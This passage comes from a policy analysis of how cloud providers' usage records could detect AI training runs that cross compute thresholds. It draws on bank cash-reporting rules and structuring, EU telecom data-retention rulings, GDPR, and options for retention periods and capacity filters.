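At the end of the run, the HyperPod reports would cover about 23 million of the 70 million H100-hours. An auditor who relied on them would estimate 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the true figure. The entry for Slurm is also optimistic, because a customer that runs its own scheduler on rented machines may well delete the whole database when it returns the machines.

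Billing data would be kept long enough for most checks, but the readings needed to measure utilization might not be. A provider that had deleted those readings would have to go back to assuming utilization, unless it had kept a daily average for each customer. Over 18 months, that is only about 550 numbers per customer.

A typical training run of about 100 days fits within most of these periods, but the thresholds have no time limit. In California, hours from the first month can still matter when the developer updates the model three years later. Under the EU AI Act, a developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, who must keep the model's technical documentation, including its training compute, available for ten years after the model goes on the market. A cloud provider that kept only the records tax law requires might be unable to check the compute figure for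 most of those ten years.

The retention periods in the two abandoned US proposals would not have closed this gap, because the files they covered did not include hours of use.

### Bank cash reports and the one-day window

US banks have checked their customers' cash transactions against a fixed threshold since the early 1970s. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must file a Currency Transaction Report when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank has 15 days to file it and must keep a copy for five years.

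The bank adds up the cash transactions that it knows one person made, or that others made on that person's behalf, within one business day. It counts cash paid in separately from cash paid out. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon triggers a report. If the second deposit comes a day later, the bank does not have to file one.

For the cash-report test alone, a bank could keep a running total for each customer and reset it every night. A compute provider cannot reset its totals, because a training run may take months and the run's total remains relevant afterwards. The provider also has to start counting before it knows which customers will cross the threshold.

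The short window makes cash reports easy to avoid, and some customers began splitting their deposits across days or banks. According to Egan and Heim, regulators barely enforced the reporting duty until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in both reports and evasion. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, a practice known as structuring. The 2001 PATRIOT Act, which Egan and Heim credit with creating the offense, only extended it. Structuring is a crime even if the money is legal. Someone who deposits $9,000 a day for ten days to avoid the report commits the offense, but a shop that deposits the same amounts because it takes in that much each day does not.

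A bank needs an account's history to notice ten days of $9,000 deposits, because a total that resets every night would miss the pattern. Banks already keep these histories because customers expect a correct balance. US law also requires them to keep account statements and copies of most checks above $100 for five years, whether or not the customer ever triggers a report. Cash reporting therefore covers only large transactions but depends on records of nearly everyone's transactions.

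The US Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* in 1974. It reasoned that a bank does not conduct a search or seizure by keeping a record without disclosing it to the government. On that view, a duty to keep compute totals would raise constitutional questions mainly when officials asked to see them.

### Changes to cash reporting in 2025 and 2026

The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972, although US prices have risen about eightfold, so it now covers much smaller sums in real terms. A fixed compute threshold could similarly cover more activity as computing gets cheaper. Egan and Heim expected their proposal to cover more developers over time, because the compute used in training was doubling every six to twelve months.

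The Trump administration wants to reduce what banks report. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving toward relaxing the requirements (Hill, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, 2026). The Treasury may raise the reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Cloud providers could easily adopt the second change by asking fewer questions of customers whose identity and business they had known for years. This would do little to detect a threshold crossing, since a long-standing customer can train a large model too.

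FinCEN's guidance of October 2025 says that transactions close to $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a suspicious activity report, which banks file when they suspect a crime. A compute regulator would also have to decide whether to require a report on a customer only because they stopped at 90 percent of the threshold. National Law Review's *FinCEN Director’s Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* describes a broader rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026, which would judge banks' compliance programs more by their effectiveness than by their procedures.

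FinCEN has moved in the other direction near the Mexican border. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* reports that check cashers, currency exchanges and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. The current order runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. The businesses must keep the records for at least five years after the order ends, including any renewals, so they must keep a report from the first week until at least March 2032.

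FinCEN could lower the cash threshold at a day's notice because each report covers only that day's transactions, but a regulator that lowered a compute threshold would need records of months or years of earlier usage.

Financial institutions must record details of money transfers of $3,000 or more. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve planned to lower this threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers, but withdrew the plan in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). Keely (2026), in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, describes the plan as controversial and notes that it would also have applied to cryptocurrency. It met strong resistance even though it mainly concerned records and the information that institutions pass to one another, not reports to the government. A very low recording threshold for compute could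 meet similar opposition, though it would affect companies more than private individuals.

### Telephone bills and Digital Rights Ireland

European telephone law, by contrast, makes deletion the default. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, an operator must erase or anonymize traffic data, such as who called whom, when and for how long, once it no longer needs the data to transmit the call. It may keep what it needs for billing, but only until the customer can no longer lawfully challenge the bill and the operator can no longer pursue payment. In Germany this usually means six months after the operator sends the bill. Customers also have a right to bills that do not list individual calls.

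The directive does not cover the rental of chips. If a similar rule did, a provider could keep hourly usage rows for as long as the customer could dispute them, but would then have to delete them. The provider would still keep the invoice for tax purposes. If the limit were six months, the rows for most of an 18-month run would be deleted by the time the run ended.

In 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive, which required operators to keep traffic and location data for between six months and two years. The data included the caller, the recipient, the time, the duration, the device and the location of mobile phones, but not the content of calls or messages. It was kept for use in investigating serious crime.

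The Court of Justice struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* in April 2014. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data could help. But it held that requiring operators to retain the data was an interference with privacy in itself, even before anyone looked at it. Taken together, the data could reveal people's habits, movements and social relationships. The Court then found that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary, for several reasons:

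- It covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to serious crime.
- It set no objective limit on which authorities could use the data and required no prior approval by a court or independent body.
- It set the same range of retention periods for all data, without criteria for choosing a period.
- It did not do enough to prevent abuse or ensure that operators destroyed the data at the end.

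A compute rule that required every provider to keep every customer's full usage file for several years would repeat much of this design. Heim and colleagues cite communications data retention, for example in Australia, as a precedent for using private companies as regulatory intermediaries. The European case shows that courts may accept the purpose of such a rule and still annul it because it is too broad.

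### Later rulings on telephone data

National governments kept similar laws, and the Court has since ruled on many of them. In *Tele2 Sverige* in 2016, it held that EU law does not allow general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. It would accept targeted retention if objective evidence connects the people covered with serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* in 2020, it allowed general retention for a limited time if a member state faces a serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable.

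A data retention law can be unlawful even if its retention periods are short. In *SpaceNet* in 2022, the EU Court of Justice rejected German rules that required operators to keep location data for four weeks and most other traffic data for ten weeks. It found that even a few weeks of such data could reveal a great deal about someone's private life.

The way operators store data can affect whether general retention is lawful. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* case in 2024, about online copyright infringement, the Court allowed general retention of internet addresses if operators kept them strictly separate from other data. In September 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's Advocates General, proposed extending this approach to traffic and location data under strict conditions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).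 Operators would have to keep the categories of data separate for the whole retention period, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life.

Szpunar found that Belgium's 2022 law failed this test. He also objected that in some circumstances it let operators decide which data to keep and for how long. His opinion does not bind the Court, which was still deliberating when he gave it. Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* points out that Ireland's law also lacks an explicit requirement to separate the data and might need amending if the Court agrees with him.

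The rules may change. Root.cz's *Uchovávání dat o síťovém provozu v EU opět na scéně*, a Czech news report from January 2026, describes a plan discussed by EU member states to require retention again. Most of the countries favor a period of at least a year. The plan would cover hosting and cloud storage as well as telephone and internet operators. The evidence for it is a single report of closed meetings, and the data would identify users, not measure their compute. Mondaq's *Digital Networks Act And CSA 2.0* reports that the European Commission also proposed in January 2026 to replace core parts of the ePrivacy Directive with a new Digital Networks Act.

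### Company totals and personal data

Unlike the people in these telephone cases, the customers near a compute threshold are companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about an identified or identifiable natural person, so a record that a company used 2 million H100-hours in March is not normally personal data. The Court of Justice held in 2010 that a company could rely on the EU's data-protection right only to the extent that its official name identifies a natural person.

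Some records kept alongside the usage records are personal, including the name of the employee who opened the account, login times and IP addresses, and beneficial owners' details. An individual researcher may also rent chips in their own name. A provider can limit the privacy problem by keeping these details out of the file it uses to count compute.

It could also replace the customer's name with a code. Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* describes a Commission proposal under which the same data could be personal for one organization but not another, depending on whether each has reasonable means to identify the individual. The GDPR might then not apply to coded totals held by a central body that received nothing else, though it would still apply to the provider, which has the key. The law has not settled this yet. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on changes to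 EU data and privacy rules only in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

A company's objection is mainly commercial. If its use jumps from 2,000 to 20,000 H100s, a competitor who saw the totals could guess that it has started training a new model and perhaps when it will finish. EU and US law can protect such information as a trade secret if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. But the EU's Trade Secrets Directive does not override laws that require disclosure to public authorities. The objection is therefore a good reason to restrict who sees the totals, but a much weaker reason not to keep them.

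### Whether billing totals become a standing record

Supporters of compute oversight argue that it needs little or no new data. Egan and Heim write that a provider already has usage information for its customers, so their approach "does not require privacy trade-offs to be effective". Heim and colleagues describe record keeping as collecting specific data without actively processing it, and say providers already collect such data to some extent. They suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. On this account, a customer who stays below the threshold loses no privacy, because the provider would have the same bill on file anyway and the government would never see it.

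The objection is that a threshold rule changes what usage records are for. To find the few customers who cross the threshold, a provider has to check every customer's records, including those of customers who never come near it. It may also have to keep data it would otherwise delete, connect accounts it would otherwise treat separately, and make the result available to a regulator. Egan and Heim's proposal would have providers continuously monitor use, share information with other providers, and report customers who fit a government profile of high risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) warns that naive or poorly scoped compute governance poses significant privacy risks and could centralize power.

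The two sides are partly talking about different things, one about the data itself and the other about the uses a law would add. Comparing an ordinary billing record with one kept for threshold detection shows where they differ.

| Test | Record kept for billing | Record kept to detect crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Charging the customer, settling disputes and paying tax | Finding customers who may have legal duties |
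| Detail | Use of individual machines, sometimes by the hour | Monthly accelerator-hours by chip type are enough for a customer total |
| Duration | Months or years, depending on the record | At least as long as the training period, possibly as long as the model remains in use |
| Access | Provider, customer, auditors and tax authorities | The same people, plus an AI regulator |
| Linkage | The accounts that one customer pays for at one provider | All accounts with the same owner, possibly at several providers |

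The supporters have the better argument about the level of detail. A monthly total reveals less than the usage file the provider calculates it from, and much less than a list of telephone calls. The reasoning in *Digital Rights Ireland* depends heavily on what call data reveals about private life, and nobody could reconstruct a person's movements from a company's chip-hours.

A three-year retention period would add almost nothing to what AWS already keeps for billing, but it would require providers to keep telemetry or job records that now expire within weeks or months for much longer. A rule that covered "usage records" without specifying which ones could therefore create a large new archive by accident.

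The purpose is new but not necessarily objectionable. Companies routinely keep invoices because tax authorities might inspect them, and few people would call this surveillance. The risk is that the records will later be used for other purposes. Heim and colleagues mention several for provider records, including export controls, investigations after accidents, national statistics on compute and environmental reporting. Each may be reasonable, but a customer told that the records exist only to enforce a training threshold would have grounds to complain. A law could prevent this by limiting how the records may be used.

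Access is harder to limit because other laws may override a promise to restrict it. Heim and colleagues cite a US surveillance law under which the government ordered Microsoft in 2022 to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and a Chinese law that requires companies to assist the intelligence services. A foreign customer may reasonably worry more about who else could demand the records than about the AI regulator. Providers already hold the billing data, so a threshold rule would add to this risk mainly by extending how long they keep it or making it easier to search.

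The largest change would be linking records across providers. A provider's ordinary accounts show what each customer owes, but pooled totals from several providers would show a developer's entire rented capacity, which none of those providers knows today. The objection is therefore strongest against pooling and fairly weak against a total that each provider keeps for itself. However, a rule without pooling would lose much of its value, because pooling makes it possible to detect training split across providers.

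A cloud provider that reports only threshold crossings still needs records from before each crossing, because the cumulative total includes earlier usage. It does not need to keep records on every customer or preserve every detail.

### Deleting detail and old totals

A provider can add each month's accelerator-hours to a running total and then delete the hourly rows. Slurm administrators can already do something similar by setting it to delete individual job records but keep each account's aggregated usage for longer. The provider should keep the hourly rows until the customer can no longer dispute the bill, because an error in the total is almost impossible to find without them.

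A total does not show which model the hours trained. To preserve that evidence, the provider could sign the detailed file, give it to the customer and then delete its own copy. The signature would prevent the customer from altering the file undetected. An honest customer would have good reason to keep the file as proof that several models had shared the hours. If a dishonest customer threw it away, the provider would still have the total.

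Old subtotals could also expire, for example after 18 months. The provider would then keep no long history for most customers, but it could miss models that developers build in stages. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model in the first six months and another 2 × 10^24 on an update in month 25, the model crosses the European threshold, but the 18-month total includes only the update.

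Keeping the totals for three years would catch this case, though not a later update. As a compromise, the provider might vary the period by customer. It could delete subtotals after 18 months if the customer's total had stayed below, say, a tenth of the threshold, and keep the others for longer. The customers with short records would then be those least likely to have trained a model near the threshold.

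### Recording only customers with enough hardware

Exempting small customers from recording is probably the most effective reduction. Even in 8-bit arithmetic at full utilization, it takes about 1,070 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in 18 months, and about 107 to reach the European threshold. A customer with fewer chips cannot cross the threshold in that time on a single provider's hardware. The provider can apply this test without any usage history, because its systems already track how many chips each customer currently holds.

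The Court of Justice found that the Data Retention Directive lacked an objective connection between the people in the records and the purpose of keeping them. This kind of filter comes close to providing that connection. It also excludes most individuals, because 107 H100s at $5 per GPU-hour cost about $13,000 a day, which few people would spend out of their own pockets.

The filter needs a margin for customers who later rent more chips. Someone could rent 1,000 H100s for a year, stay just below the Californian cutoff, and then add thousands more. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the unrecorded use in that year would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The 8-bit ceiling would be 6.2 × 10^25, more than half of the threshold. If recording started at 107 H100s instead, the unrecorded use at one provider could not exceed 10^25 FLOP in any 18 months, which is a tenth of the Californian threshold.

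Keeping the same margin for the European threshold would mean starting records at about 11 H100s, enough to require two of AWS's eight-chip machines. That would include many startups and university groups. A regulator would have to either record them or accept a larger gap, perhaps by starting at 50 chips and leaving up to half of the threshold unrecorded.

A capacity filter also has to treat linked accounts as one customer, or a developer could avoid the filter by holding 100 chips in each of twenty accounts. This brings back part of the linkage problem, though only within one provider. For totals from several providers, a central body could follow the principle in Szpunar's opinion by storing the coded totals separately from the names and joining them only when a total crossed the threshold. This separation would protect customers less within a single provider, because its billing department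 already has both the names and the totals.

Instead of requiring advance retention, a regulator could issue a preservation order, which would tell a provider to stop deleting a named customer's records once the regulator had grounds for suspicion. The Court of Justice accepted this approach for telephone data in 2020, under the name "expedited retention". It doesn't affect other customers' records, but it works only while the suspect's records still exist. For a HyperPod cluster with default settings, the order would have to arrive within 180 days of the earliest usage it was meant to cover.
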